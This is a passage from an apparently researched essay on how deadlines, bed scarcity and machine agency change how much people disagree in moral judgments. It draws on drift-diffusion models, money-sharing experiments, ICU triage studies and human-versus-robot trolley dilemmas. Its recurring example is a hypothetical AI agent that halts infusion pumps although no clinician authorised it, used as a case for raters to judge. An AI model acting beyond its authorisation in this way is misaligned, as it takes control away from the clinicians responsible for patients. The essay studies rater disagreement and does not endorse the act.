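Deadlines have clearer effects in some other moral choices. In *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, Persson and Tinghög (2023) recruited 1,501 people online, gave half of them deadlines and made the other half wait. In one task, those with a deadline had seven seconds to choose between an equal division of money with a stranger, 10 each, and an unequal one.

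Hurry made people less willing to end up behind a stranger and more willing to end up ahead. When the alternative to equality was 8 for themselves and 16 for the stranger, 92% of hurried people and 86% of delayed people chose equality, so hurry lowered the variance in choices from 0.12 to 0.07. When the alternative was 12 for themselves and 4 for the stranger, 70% of hurried people and 77% of delayed people chose equality, so hurry raised the variance from 0.18 to 0.21.

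The same people rated four statements that set practical benefits against moral values, such as whether some aspects of humanity are too sacred to violate for any material gain, on a seven-point scale. These ratings are some of the best direct evidence on spread. For two statements, the standard deviation was about 7% higher among hurried people (1.37 against 1.28, and 1.67 against 1.56), and for the other two it was practically the same. With about 750 people in each group, the standard error of each comparison is nearly 4%, so neither difference is quite statistically significant at the usual threshold. Most of the first difference also disappears after adjusting for how close the average rating was to the end of the scale.

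Men and women reacted differently to the deadline. Hurry made men 0.15 points more accepting of beneficial but morally repugnant acts and women 0.12 points less accepting. Men were more accepting to begin with, so the gap between the two groups widened by about a quarter of a point. The average over the four statements doesn't show this, because it differed by less than a hundredth of a point between hurried and delayed people. Persson and Tinghög looked for a difference between men and women only after seeing the data, so the result needs to be replicated.

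Some of the extra spread may come from people choosing inconsistently. In the money task, 18% of people who were hurried made choices that fit no version of the researchers' model of preferences, compared with 13% of people who were made to wait.

In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) found that hurried people also punish less discriminately. In each of 20 rounds, players chose whether to cooperate with a new partner or profit at the partner's expense, and could then pay to fine the partner. When players had five seconds for each decision, they were less likely to fine a partner specifically for exploiting them. They were more likely to fine partners who had cooperated when the players themselves had not, and more likely to impose fines regardless of what had happened. If hurried raters treat AI agents the same way, their scores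 will depend less on the agent's conduct and more on noise.

More time didn't have a consistent effect either. In a second experiment, players who had to think for 30 seconds before deciding on a fine punished exploitation more than players who could decide at once. In a third, everyone had to think for 30 seconds, and players told to consider their own profit punished exploitation less than players told to consider fairness. So an unhurried judgment depends partly on what the person spent the time thinking about, and can't simply be taken as their true view.

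Zhang and Huang (2026), in *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, report much larger effects than the other studies. They gave 120 Chinese students everyday dilemmas in which helping someone meant abandoning an important task. The students chose to help a stranger 18.8% of the time with no time limit and 34.7% of the time with 1.9 seconds to decide. For a friend, the figures were 91.2% and 98.2%. The deadline made students more likely to help in both cases, but because the starting rates differed, the variance rose from 0.15 to 0.23 for strangers and fell from 0.08 to 0.02 for friends.

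The paper also reports the standard deviation of individual students' rates of helping. For strangers, it was 7.1 percentage points with no limit and 11.3 with the 1.9-second limit. The first figure is what chance alone would produce if every student had the same 18.8% probability of helping in each of 30 dilemmas. The second is higher than the 8.7 points expected from chance at the new average, so real differences between students seem to have appeared under the deadline. For acquaintances, however, the standard deviation fell from 8.3 to 6.1 with the limit. Each group had only 40 students, and it is odd that students with no limit differed so little in how helpful they were.

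Players of *Detroit: Become Human* also seem to behave better when a countdown is running. *Moral Minds in Gaming* (Holl and Melzer, 2021) analysed the game's worldwide statistics on players' choices and found that players tended to do the right thing, and did so more often under time pressure or when nonhuman characters were involved. *Kill or Spare* found the same effect of time pressure in a laboratory experiment in which 101 people played four chapters with up to 13 moral decisions.

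Since most players already chose the moral option, a further rise in that share probably means that they agreed more. But the timed decisions were different from the untimed ones. If the game's designers tended to put countdowns on rescues, where the right choice is obvious, players would agree more on the timed decisions even if the countdown had no effect.

### How a deadline can push people together or apart

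Psychologists developed the drift-diffusion model to explain quick decisions in memory and perception, and it can produce both convergence and divergence. It treats a yes/no decision as a running tally of evidence. For a rater deciding whether the agent was right to halt the infusion pumps, it works as follows:

1. The tally starts at a point z, somewhere between a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of a.
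2. From moment to moment, the tally moves by an average amount v, called the drift, plus random noise. A positive drift means that the arguments, as this rater weighs them, favour the halt.
3. When the tally reaches the upper limit, the rater approves. If it reaches 0 first, the rater disapproves.
4. A deadline brings the limits closer together, so the rater settles for less evidence.

If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, the chance that the rater approves is

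(1 − exp(−2vz)) / (1 − exp(−2va)).

Suppose the drift is 0.2, a mild leaning toward approval. If the limits are 2 apart and the tally starts in the middle, z is 1 and the chance of approval is 0.33 / 0.55, or 0.60. If a deadline moves the limits to 1 apart, z is 0.5 and the chance is 0.18 / 0.33, or 0.55. The rater answers about four times as fast, but noise has more influence on the answers. For a rater with the opposite leaning, a drift of −0.2, the chance of approval rises from 0.40 to 0.45. The deadline therefore makes each rater less consistent and brings their chances of approval closer together.

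The result changes if raters begin with a bias. Suppose the first rater's tally starts 0.25 above the middle, perhaps because this rater usually sides with whoever is trying to save lives. Moving the limits from 2 apart to 1 apart raises the chance of approval from 0.71 (0.39 / 0.55) to 0.79 (0.26 / 0.33), because the head start then covers half the distance from the middle to the upper limit instead of a quarter. For a rater with the opposite leaning and the opposite head start, the chance falls from 0.29 to 0.21, so the gap between the two raters widens.

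Raters may also share a head start but weigh the arguments differently, which is close to what dual-process theory assumes about people's first reactions. In the table, one rater has a drift of 0.2 and the other −0.2. The last two columns show the share of total variance that comes from stable differences between raters in a panel split equally between the two types.

| Where the tallies start | Chance of approval, limits 2 apart | Chance of approval, limits 1 apart | Between-rater share, 2 apart | Between-rater share, 1 apart |
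|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the middle | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 4% | 1% |
| Each 0.25 toward the rater's own leaning | 0.71 and 0.29 | 0.79 and 0.21 | 18% | 33% |
| Both 0.25 toward approval | 0.71 and 0.53 | 0.79 and 0.71 | 4% | 1% |

In the first two rows, half of the answers are approvals with or without the deadline, and the variance stays at 0.25. A researcher who asked each rater once would conclude that the deadline did nothing, although it made raters more alike in the first row and less alike in the second. If each rater judged the case twice, the chance of giving the same answer both times would fall from 52% to barely above 50% in the first row and rise from 59% to 66% in the second, so hurry can make people more consistent with themselves. In the third row, approval rises from 62% to 75% and the variance falls from 0.24 to 0.19, which a researcher could see even by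 asking each rater once.

The divergence in the second row depends on the assumption that the head start stays at 0.25 when the limits move closer together. If it shrank in proportion, to 0.125, the first rater's chance of approval would be 0.67 instead of 0.71, and the raters would converge. The mathematics doesn't determine whether the head start shrinks.

### Two experiments on sharing money

In *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, Chen and Krajbich (2018) simulated the model with the same limits and head start, then tested it on people. Each of 102 subjects made 200 choices about dividing money with someone else. In one choice, they could take 95 and leave the other person 18, or take 85 and leave 21. They had two seconds to make a quarter of the choices, had to wait ten seconds before making another quarter, and had no time limit for the rest.

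Under the two-second limit, people who were generous without a limit became more generous, and people who were selfish became more selfish. With the ten-second delay, the selfish people became less selfish. The generous people became slightly less generous, though that change could be due to chance. People sorted by one noisy measurement tend to score closer to the average on the next. This statistical artefact would have weakened the effect of the two-second limit, since the hurried choices moved further from the average.

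Chen and Krajbich found the head starts in separate data. They used choices made without a time limit to estimate each person's starting point on a scale where 0 is the threshold for the generous choice, 1 is the threshold for the selfish choice and 0.5 is neutral. The average starting point was 0.56 for people who were more selfish under the two-second limit than after the delay, and 0.45 for people who were more generous. The model with head starts fit better than the model without them for 71 of the 102 subjects, so some people apparently had little or no bias. For those people, the model predicts that time pressure mostly adds noise.

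Even under the two-second limit, people took longer when they valued the two options almost equally. This suggests they were still comparing the options, though less thoroughly, rather than switching to a separate intuitive system.

In *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*, Teoh, Yao and colleagues (2020) give a different explanation, based on what people look at first. They tracked the eyes of 60 people who accepted or rejected divisions of money with a limit of either 1.5 or 10 seconds. Under the tighter limit, people on average looked first at their own payoff, but they also differed more from one another in where they looked. Those who looked early at their own payoff made more selfish choices. On this account, hurried people decide largely on whatever they check first, which varies from person to person.

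Some of Teoh and colleagues' results conflict with Chen and Krajbich's. People's generosity under the looser limit did not predict how the tight limit would change it. The deadline seemed to create new differences between people, which faded with more time, rather than exaggerate existing ones. Average generosity fell slightly under the tight limit, from 41% to 37% of choices, but not in two repeats of the experiment. Teoh and colleagues also fitted a version of the head-start model to their data. It could not reliably predict how the deadline would change each person's generosity, whereas their model based on eye movements did so moderately well.

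Their second experiment is the most persuasive evidence for the attention account. They had 200 people click to uncover each payoff, and on some trials required them to uncover a particular one first. Under the tight limit, people who had to uncover their own payoff first chose more selfishly, and people who had to uncover the other person's first chose more generously. With more time, the order made little difference.

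Both explanations may be partly right. Adding head starts to the attention model slightly improved its predictions of how generous people were under the tight limit, but not its predictions of how the limit changed their behavior. Either way, the experiments support the possibility that a deadline increases the differences between people without consistently moving the average.

### Hurried judgments of an AI's actions

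These were choices about dividing money, and the chooser usually had money at stake. People who rate an AI's actions usually aren't paid according to their verdict, so applying the results to them is an inference.

Some data on AI decisions make the inference more plausible. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, analysed 22,451 judgments from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. They estimated how much each of 1,727 Americans valued features such as a pedestrian's age, and used those values to predict that person's answers. People were slowest when the predicted chance of each answer was close to 50%. This fits the drift-diffusion model, in which a weak drift takes longer to carry the tally to a limit. It also fits the kidney-allocation studies, in which people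 were least consistent on close calls. But nobody on the website faced a deadline, so the data can't show whether time pressure makes people disagree more.

Like Chen and Krajbich's subjects, raters also make many similar choices in a row. Chen and Krajbich suggest that people who keep giving the same answer may move their starting point toward it to save time. A crowd worker who has just approved forty halts could start the next judgment close to approval, while one who has spent the morning marking agents down for acting without permission could start close to disapproval. A tight deadline would then widen the gap between their judgments, even if they would mostly agree after a minute's thought.

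In *Ethical Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, 61 people watched videos of a simulated automated vehicle and were to intervene if they thought it should change lanes. Five pedestrians appeared in one lane one to three seconds before impact, sometimes with a single pedestrian in the other, so participants had to judge the vehicle's behaviour quickly. They steered away from the group of five. As in the video game, the emergency itself set the deadline, so the experiment can't separate the effect of urgency from that of time pressure.

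The two explanations lead to different advice for the pump case. If raters lean toward one answer before they read the form, rewriting it won't remove that bias, and the best remedy is to allow more time. If attention matters more, the layout of the form could change the verdict. With eight seconds to answer, most raters may approve of the halt if the form begins with the forty patients at risk, but object if it begins with the fact that no clinician authorised the halt. Two developers using different layouts could then collect opposite labels from similar raters, and each would see high agreement. Varying the order of the facts between raters and comparing their verdicts would reveal the problem.

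## What medical triage shows about disagreement under scarcity

When a hospital has fewer intensive care beds than patients who need them, staff must perform triage, deciding whom to treat first, or at all. Researchers study triage by describing a patient to doctors and changing only whether the hospital has several free beds or one. The patient is equally ill either way, but taking the last bed may leave somebody else without one. Scarcity therefore adds a conflict, and it also raises the stakes because a second life may depend on the answer.

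### Four principles for one bed

Suppose three patients need the last bed, and every doctor accepts the invented figures below.

| Patient | Survival without the bed | Survival with the bed | Years left if they survive | Expected lives saved | Expected life-years saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 70 | 20% | 80% | 10 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Aged 25 | 50% | 80% | 50 | 0.3 | 15 |
| Aged 50 | 2% | 22% | 20 | 0.2 | 4 |

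A doctor who wants to save the most lives would choose the 70-year-old, because the bed adds most to that patient's chance of survival. A doctor who wants to save the most years of life would choose the 25-year-old. One who puts the worst off first would choose the 50-year-old, who is closest to death. But some people think the worst off is whoever has had the least life so far, which favours the 25-year-old. A doctor who wants to give every patient an equal chance would draw lots.

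None of these doctors has made a factual mistake. If three beds were free, they would all admit all three patients and might never learn that they disagreed. Similarly, raters of the pump case can agree on paging a nurse while there is time.

*Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice* (Abma, Olthuis and colleagues, 2023) reviews international comparisons of official triage guidelines and reports that all of the guidelines rest mainly on maximising benefit, measured in lives or life-years saved. The Dutch guideline adds other principles as tie-breakers. Doctors first exclude patients who are unlikely to benefit, then compare the rest mainly on their chance of survival. If patients are still tied, priority goes to health workers who caught COVID-19 while protective equipment was scarce, then to the younger age group, and finally to whoever wins a draw.

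### From several free beds to the last one

In *Development of an algorithm to aid triage decisions for intensive care unit* (Ramos, Perondi and colleagues, 2016), nine senior physicians in São Paulo judged 40 short case descriptions based on real patients. For each case, they said whether intensive care was appropriate if beds were plentiful, and whether they would give the patient the last bed. An algorithm sorted the patients into four priority classes. Class 1 patients needed active treatment such as a ventilator, and class 4 patients had advanced disease or severe dependence that made intensive care unlikely to help. The variances below come from the published percentages.

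| Priority class | Would admit, beds free | Would admit, last bed | Variance, beds free | Variance, last bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 83.7% | 0 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 94% | 61.2% | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 95.2% | 45.2% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 67.1% | 16.8% | 0.22 | 0.14 |

In the first three classes, nearly every answer favoured admission when beds were free, so scarcity brought opinion closer to an even split. In class 4, the physicians were already divided without scarcity, and scarcity moved most of them to refusal. The threshold model predicts this pattern if a shortage makes every doctor demand a stronger case for admission.

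These figures only roughly show how much physicians disagreed about any one patient, because each row combines different patients. For example, the physicians would have given the last bed to class 3 patients 45% of the time. They may have split almost evenly over each patient, or agreed to admit some and refuse the others. The algorithm also relied on each physician's answers about the patient, so the same patient could be in class 2 for one physician and class 3 for another.

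Combining patients can overstate, but not understate, the average disagreement among physicians who put a patient in the same class. The near-consensus when beds are free is therefore fairly reliable, but the rise in disagreement when only one bed is left could partly reflect differences between patients.

A later randomised trial avoids this problem. In *Impact of nonclinical factors on intensive care unit admission decisions*, Ramos, Ranzani and colleagues (2021) showed the same patients to 125 Brazilian intensive care doctors. For each patient, they told some doctors that three beds were free and the others that only one was left.

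| Patient | Admitted, beds free | Admitted, last bed | Variance, beds free | Variance, last bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong candidate | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Less clear-cut candidate | 97% | 89% | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Poor candidate | 54% | 32% | 0.25 | 0.22 |

When beds were scarce, the doctors remained unanimous about one patient, but were slightly more divided over another and slightly less divided over the third. The change for the less clear-cut candidate could be due to chance. The doctors split almost evenly over the poor candidate even when admission did not deprive anyone else of a bed, so scarcity did not create that disagreement, though it gave doctors who were inclined to refuse another reason to do so.

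The researchers had classed the poor candidate as an obvious refusal because more than 80% of a panel of eight doctors, meaning at least seven, agreed to refuse that patient the last bed. In the trial, however, 32% of doctors gave that patient the bed. If 68% of all doctors would refuse, at least seven of a random eight would refuse about one time in five. Anyone who uses a small panel to pick out uncontroversial cases will therefore include some that a larger group would disagree about.

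The trial also tested the effect of hurry by telling some doctors to answer quickly and intuitively, with distracting videos and sounds and a three-minute alarm for each case. Among the undistracted doctors, 44% admitted the poor candidate both when beds were free and when only one was left. Among the distracted doctors, 62% did so when beds were free and 14% when only one was left, so the variance fell from 0.24 to 0.12. This suggests that hurried doctors respond more to scarcity, but 41% of the distracted group dropped out before the end, compared with 17% of the others. The two groups also took about the same time to finish, so the alarm may not have made the doctors work faster.

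Responses also depended on how the choice was set up. When asked whether to give the last bed to an urgent patient or keep it for someone awaiting planned surgery, 19% of respondents kept it for the surgery. In another version, the hospital had already reserved the bed, and doctors could cancel the reservation to admit one of two urgent patients. Only 4% kept the reservation. The extra urgent patient may explain some of that difference.

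### Disagreement about prognosis and benefit

If conflict drives disagreement, borderline patients should divide doctors most. *The ICUPASS Study* (Chacko, Kanna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 84 intensive care professionals in the English West Midlands and analysed 83 responses. Eight consultants had already sorted the ten vignettes into clear admissions, clear refusals and ambiguous cases. Participants rated how likely they were to admit each patient and how stressful the decision was on a ten-point scale.

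The paper reports the most variability and stress for ambiguous cases, but its figures only partly support this. Among the 47 senior doctors who make admission decisions, the middle half of the ratings spanned 4 points for both ambiguous cases and clear admissions, but 2 for clear refusals. Their median stress was 5 for both ambiguous cases and clear admissions. Ratings from the 36 other participants, mostly nurses and junior doctors, varied most for clear refusals, where the middle half spanned 6 points. Cases that senior doctors consider hopeless may seem less clear-cut to people who don't make the decision.

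Participants also rated how likely they would be to admit each patient if resources were unlimited. The median rating fell from 5 to 3, and the ratings spread out. For ambiguous cases, the middle half of the senior doctors' ratings spanned 6 points instead of 4. This seems to contradict the Brazilian results, in which free beds made admission more likely and usually reduced disagreement among doctors. But unlimited resources could include well-staffed ordinary wards, and Chacko and colleagues suggest that hospitals now use intensive care as a safety net for patients whom such wards could manage. Ratings would also vary more if participants read the question in different ways.

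Professional background explains little of the disagreement. Dahine, Mardini and Jayaraman (2016), in *The Perceived Likelihood of Outcome of Critical Care Patients*, gave five real cases to 21 Canadian intensivists, who run intensive care units, and 22 internists, who refer patients to them. Intensivists would have accepted 77% of the patients into intensive care and internists 74%. But within each group, doctors agreed on whom to accept little more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.02 among intensivists and 0.07 among internists.

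The intensivists accepted most patients, so any two of them would have given the same answer about 65% of the time, but their acceptance rate hardly varied across the five patients.

Some of this disagreement was about facts. Doctors within each group agreed only slightly on whether each patient would leave intensive care alive (kappa was 0.15 among the intensivists and 0.09 among the internists). Some of the disagreement was probably about how aggressively to treat patients. The two groups made similar predictions, but about half of the internists' answers ruled out resuscitation and intensive care, compared with under a third of the intensivists'.

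Clinicians seem to agree more about how ill someone is than about what treatment would achieve. Grepperud, Holman and Wangen (2014), in *Factors explaining priority setting at community mental health centres*, had 42 Norwegian clinicians assess 20 referrals. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was between 0.55 and 0.67 for measures of severity, but only 0.34 for the expected effect of treatment and 0.29 for its cost-effectiveness. It was 0.43 for the priority each patient should get. This resembles the research on punishment, in which people agreed about which crimes were worse but not about the sentence.

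The scales may exaggerate the gap in agreement between severity and expected effect. Clinicians rated severity out of 100 on a scale they used routinely and could practise on shared cases. They rated expected effect from 1 to 4, and 72% of those ratings were a 3, which lowers the intraclass correlation even if clinicians' ratings rarely differ by much. The cases were also planned referrals rather than emergencies.

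### What written protocols do

The São Paulo algorithm replaces one broad judgment with four closed questions. Does the patient need active treatment or only monitoring? What other illnesses do they have? How independent were they before? Does the physician expect them to die, to survive with severe disability, or to survive without it? A fixed rule then turns the answers into a priority class.

When the nine physicians chose the class by intuition, their kappa was 0.51, and a typical pair agreed on 49% of patients. When the algorithm assigned the class from their answers, kappa rose to 0.61 and agreement to 64%. The physicians no longer had to decide how much each fact should count, so they could disagree only about the facts. They still disagreed, especially about prognosis, where the median kappa was 0.52, compared with 0.74 to 0.84 for the other questions. Prognosis can determine the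 class, since a patient with advanced disease who had been living independently goes into class 3 if the physician expects survival and class 4 if the physician expects death.

More agreement doesn't prove that the classes were better. Two investigators with access to the full medical records had classified the same patients. The algorithm's classes agreed with theirs at a median kappa of 0.72, compared with 0.62 for the physicians' intuition, a difference that could be due to chance.

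Written scales can also leave a good deal of disagreement. In *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS* (2026), Deshayes, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues had 34 Swedish ambulance nurses use a four-colour scale to rate how urgently 30 imaginary patients needed a doctor. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.60. The nurses were unanimous about three patients, but nine patients received all four colours.

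Agreement was generally higher for clear emergencies than for patients with vague symptoms and near-normal vital signs. This hints that obvious urgency brings judgments together, but the emergency patients were also the most severely ill, so we can't separate the effect of urgency from that of stakes.

The nurses could override the scale by moving a patient to a more urgent colour, and did so in about 20% of assessments. Ignoring the overrides raised alpha only to 0.62, so most of the disagreement arose while the nurses were following the scale. They split almost evenly between urgent and non-urgent on four patients, mainly because they disagreed about whether a listed warning sign applied.

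Two triage protocols may conflict even if everyone applies each one identically. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* (Wunsch, Hill and colleagues, 2020) applied two American guidelines to the records of 40,439 intensive care admissions from before the pandemic. New York State's guideline excludes patients who are likely to die almost immediately even with treatment, then ranks the others by how badly their organs are failing. White and Lo's proposed guideline also uses organ failure, but adds points for illnesses that shorten life in the longer term.

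New York's rules gave the lowest priority to 3,612 admissions, and White and Lo's rules gave it to 1,738. Only 655 admissions were in both groups (kappa 0.20), though that is more than the roughly 155 expected by chance. But 1,434 of the admissions with the lowest priority under New York's rules had the highest priority under White and Lo's.

The choice of guideline would matter a great deal to these patients. They all in fact received ventilators, and 39% of those on New York's list and 56% of those on White and Lo's survived to leave hospital.

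A triage protocol can move disagreement from the doctors who apply it to the committee that writes it. Doctors in one hospital may agree almost perfectly on whom to treat first because their committee chose to prioritize short-term survival, while doctors in another hospital agree just as well on different patients because their committee chose a different criterion. Developers can produce the same effect by giving raters detailed instructions. The labels will agree more, partly because whoever wrote the instructions has already settled the contested question.

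The Netherlands and Germany, though neighbours, have adopted opposite rules on whether triage may take age and frailty into account. The Dutch guideline excludes some patients for frailty and breaks ties by age group. A German law of 2022, which the Library of Congress describes in *Germany* (2025), required doctors to consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival, and barred them from considering age, frailty or disability.

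Different teams can also reach different results with the same rules. Abma and colleagues gave the Dutch guideline to eight triage teams in four hospitals and asked them to rank fictitious patients. The rankings were mostly similar, but teams disagreed about a 22-year-old woman who had attempted suicide for the eighth time. Of the four teams that considered her, two gave her the first bed, one ranked her sixth and one refused her a bed. The other four teams considered a 17-year-old with the same history, and all ranked her first.

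Some of the differences arose because hospitals varied in what they could treat outside intensive care, and others because teams added their own considerations, in some cases to avoid choosing patients by age. Haste doesn't explain the differences, since the sessions lasted almost an hour on average.

### Deciding the rules beforehand

Without shared rules, a patient's chance of getting a bed can depend on which doctor is on duty. Chacko and colleagues worry that access to intensive care may depend on that doctor's personal philosophy and tolerance of risk. *Optimizing Scarce Resource Allocation During COVID-19*, which describes San Diego County's pandemic plan, holds that sharing resources fairly requires every hospital to use the same triage process. Writing the rules early also lets the people they might harm object before anyone's life depends on the rules, and spares doctors from inventing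 a principle during an emergency.

Rules can protect people whom doctors might otherwise undervalue. Germany passed its law because people with severe disabilities had complained to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2021 that the legislature must protect them when intensive care is scarce. Doctors then challenged the law, and in 2025 the court struck it down. It found that the law interfered with doctors' freedom to choose treatments and that the federal government had no power to regulate triage in this way.

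The court did not decide whether the triage criteria were acceptable, so its ruling only weakly supports leaving these decisions to individual doctors. The duty to protect disabled patients still stands, according to the Library of Congress. Two days after the court published its decision, Germany's federal and state disability commissioners called on the states to agree on uniform rules against discrimination (*Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, 2025).

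Many plans also take the decision away from the treating doctor, who owes loyalty to the patient and can't easily weigh that patient's claim against a stranger's. Butler, Webster and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations*, studied 41 clinicians and ethicists who took part in triage simulations in Washington State. One emergency physician wanted treating doctors kept out of decisions to withdraw resources because "their duty is to the patient primarily".

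The Washington teams saw only short, anonymous case summaries and sorted patients into five categories by prognosis. They didn't know how many beds were available, so they couldn't adjust a prognosis to keep a bed for someone else. Dutch triage teams similarly have no direct contact with patients or their families.

Distance from patients helps these teams stay impartial, but it also leaves them with less information. Several Washington participants missed what they would have noticed at the bedside, and some doubted that the summaries contained the right facts. One ethicist and nurse felt that working from a list somebody else had chosen was "a violation of some of our basic obligations as clinicians". Others thought more detail would introduce bias or make decisions impossible.

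Washington's plan breaks ties within a prognosis category by lot. A lottery gives each patient the same chance and prevents favouritism, but some participants disliked it. "We need humans to make this decision because it's that important," one emergency physician said. A critical care physician objected that some patients in a category probably have better chances than others, so a lottery could give the bed to someone less likely to survive. That objection depends on how well doctors can tell such patients apart. In the survey by Dahine and colleagues, the share of correct predictions about survival ranged from 35% to 100%, depending on the case and the group of doctors. If two patients' prognoses are close, doctors who choose the one who looks slightly better may be choosing almost at random without acknowledging it.

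The most serious objection to fixed rules is that no committee can foresee everything that matters about a patient. The Swedish nurses' overrides are one response, and they at least reduce the danger that a very ill patient will wait because the scale missed something. But if every doctor can override the rules, a patient's treatment again depends on who is on duty.

Allowing an appeal to someone outside the treating team is a compromise. If appeals can challenge only the facts, a doctor could point out that the summary omitted a recent improvement, but couldn't argue that this patient's youth should count for more. Such appeals would correct mistakes without reopening the choice of principles, provided there is time to hear them and patients with less persistent doctors don't lose out. They wouldn't satisfy the Dutch teams that avoided ranking patients by age, because those teams objected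 to the rule itself.

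## Whether it matters that the one acting is an AI

The triage studies were about what doctors would do, and most of the trolley stories had a person at the switch. Those results might not apply to the infusion-pump agent, because raters may hold it to a different standard. In experiments that change only who acts, people mostly want a machine to do what they would want a person to do, but they object much more to a machine making the decision.

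### The same dilemma with a person or a machine

Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave 1,002 US adults a story about a runaway mine train carrying four miners. Switching the train to a side rail would save the four but kill a miner working there. Some participants read that a repairman was at the switch, and others read that a repair robot was there. Two more groups read that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. One group judged the robot, and the other judged the engineers for programming it to divert the train. Chen and Xie report the percentages below, and the variances are calculated from them.

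| Who is judged | Permissible to divert | Variance | Should divert | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 0.21 | 73.1% | 0.20 |
| Robot | 71.1% | 0.21 | 78.7% | 0.17 |
| Robot, engineers mentioned | 61.8% | 0.24 | 68.3% | 0.22 |
| Engineers | 62.9% | 0.23 | 65.3% | 0.23 |

The same share of participants said the repairman and the robot were each permitted to divert the train. There was a small gap on whether each should divert it, which could be due to chance. Mentioning the engineers brought opinion closer to an even split on both questions. The share who said the robot should not divert the train rose from 21% to 32%, and 35% said the engineers should not program it to.

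Chen and Xie interpret this as a shift toward rule-based judgment when people can see the human design behind a machine. The evidence is strongest for the comparison between the programmed robot, or its engineers, and the robot whose makers go unmentioned. The drops of 5 and 8 points on the "should" question relative to the repairman could be chance. So the experiment gives stronger evidence that mentioning the designers changes how people judge a robot, and weaker evidence that people judge designers more strictly than a person at the scene.

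The repairman and the robot got the same 71.1% for partly different reasons. Participants explained their answers in a sentence or two, and a language model sorted the explanations by theme. The difference between killing and letting die came up in 14.2% of explanations about the repairman and 7.2% of those about the robot. Objections to a robot making life-and-death decisions came up in 7.6% of explanations about the robot and none about the repairman. One objection seems to have replaced the other, leaving the split unchanged. The sorting was exploratory, but it suggests that raters can be equally divided over a nurse and an AI while disagreeing about different things.

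The wording of the question also mattered. Of the 1,002 participants, 89 said that diverting the train was impermissible but should happen anyway, and 43 said it was permissible but should not happen. For these 13% of participants, the verdict a developer recorded would have depended on whether they asked if the action was permissible or if it should happen.

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* describes work by Malle and colleagues in which people found it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person for four. It also describes a study by Komatsu and colleagues that found no such difference. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and Scheutz asked people how much blame the actor at the mine deserved for what it had done. In their first experiment, people blamed a human more for diverting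 the train than for standing by (47.9 against 27.8 on a sliding scale). They blamed a mechanical-looking robot slightly less for diverting it than for standing by (24.0 against 31.4). They judged a humanoid robot, and an AI without a body, much as they judged the human. A second, larger experiment did not reproduce the difference between the human and the mechanical robot, but a third mostly did.

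In the third experiment, a quarter of people said it was wrong for the human to divert the danger, compared with 27% for the AI and 18% for the mechanical robot. The variances of these judgments were 0.19, 0.20 and 0.15. The groups were small, so the differences could easily be due to chance. Chen and Xie cite thirteen later studies in which Malle and colleagues found that people apply similar norms to humans and robots in such dilemmas, but blame humans less than robots for failing to act.

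People don't always want machines to save the most lives, either. In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, participants judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing the two people who had caused the accident. Chen and Xie also cite a finding that, when resources are scarce, people are more likely to prefer fairness over the greatest total benefit if an AI is deciding than if a human is. So the triage results may be among those that apply least well to AI. Some raters who would let a doctor choose the patient with the better prognosis might want an AI to draw lots.

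### Whether a machine should decide at all

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray instead asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for a person or a computer to make a certain kind of life-altering decision. The last two columns below show each standard deviation divided by the largest one possible for that average.

| Decision | Human: mean (SD) | Machine: mean (SD) | Human: share of maximum | Machine: share of maximum |
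|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death driving choices | 4.33 (0.74) | 2.80 (1.13) | 50% | 57% |
| Parole | 3.42 (0.95) | 1.80 (1.06) | 49% | 66% |
| Risky surgery, and the child dies | 2.81 (1.24) | 1.91 (1.04) | 62% | 62% |
| Risky surgery, and the child recovers | 3.43 (1.11) | 2.71 (1.20) | 57% | 61% |
| Missile strike that kills four children | 2.97 (1.26) | 1.69 (0.90) | 63% | 60% |

The machine got a lower average rating in every case, but the spread of ratings didn't change consistently. With roughly 110 to 120 people rating each version, only the differences in standard deviation for driving and the missile strike are clearly too large to be chance, and they go in opposite directions. Almost everyone accepted a human driver, while opinions of the self-driving car ranged widely. In the missile case, people seem to agree more about the machine, but mainly because their ratings are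 clustered at the bottom of the scale. The last two columns show almost no difference for that case.

People are more willing to let an AI enforce a rule than write one. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) asked 302 Americans whether an AI or a human would lead to more ethical outcomes at a clothing company. One group read that the company had already adopted outside labour standards and needed someone to apply them. The other read that it needed someone to decide its standards. On a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI), the average was 46.9 for applying the standards and 34.5 for setting them, so participants leaned slightly toward the human even for enforcement.

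The standard deviations were 38.4 and 34.9, both about three times the difference between the averages. Answers spread evenly along the scale would have had a standard deviation of 28.9, so many people must have answered near one end or the other. The average of 46.9 therefore reflects strong and opposite preferences rather than indifference. People's reasons were also evenly matched when the job was enforcement, with 35% mentioning that an AI has no selfish motives and 33% saying that moral matters need a human. When the job was setting the standards, the figures were 18% and 52%.

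A pump that stops an opioid infusion at the hospital's limits is enforcing a rule, while the AI agent comes closer to setting one. If people feel the same way about pumps as they do about clothing companies, raters will accept the automatic stop more readily on average but may be just as divided.

### Competence, authority, blame and repetition

People rating a human's decision usually assume that the person is qualified and allowed to make it, but they can disagree about both when an AI makes the decision.

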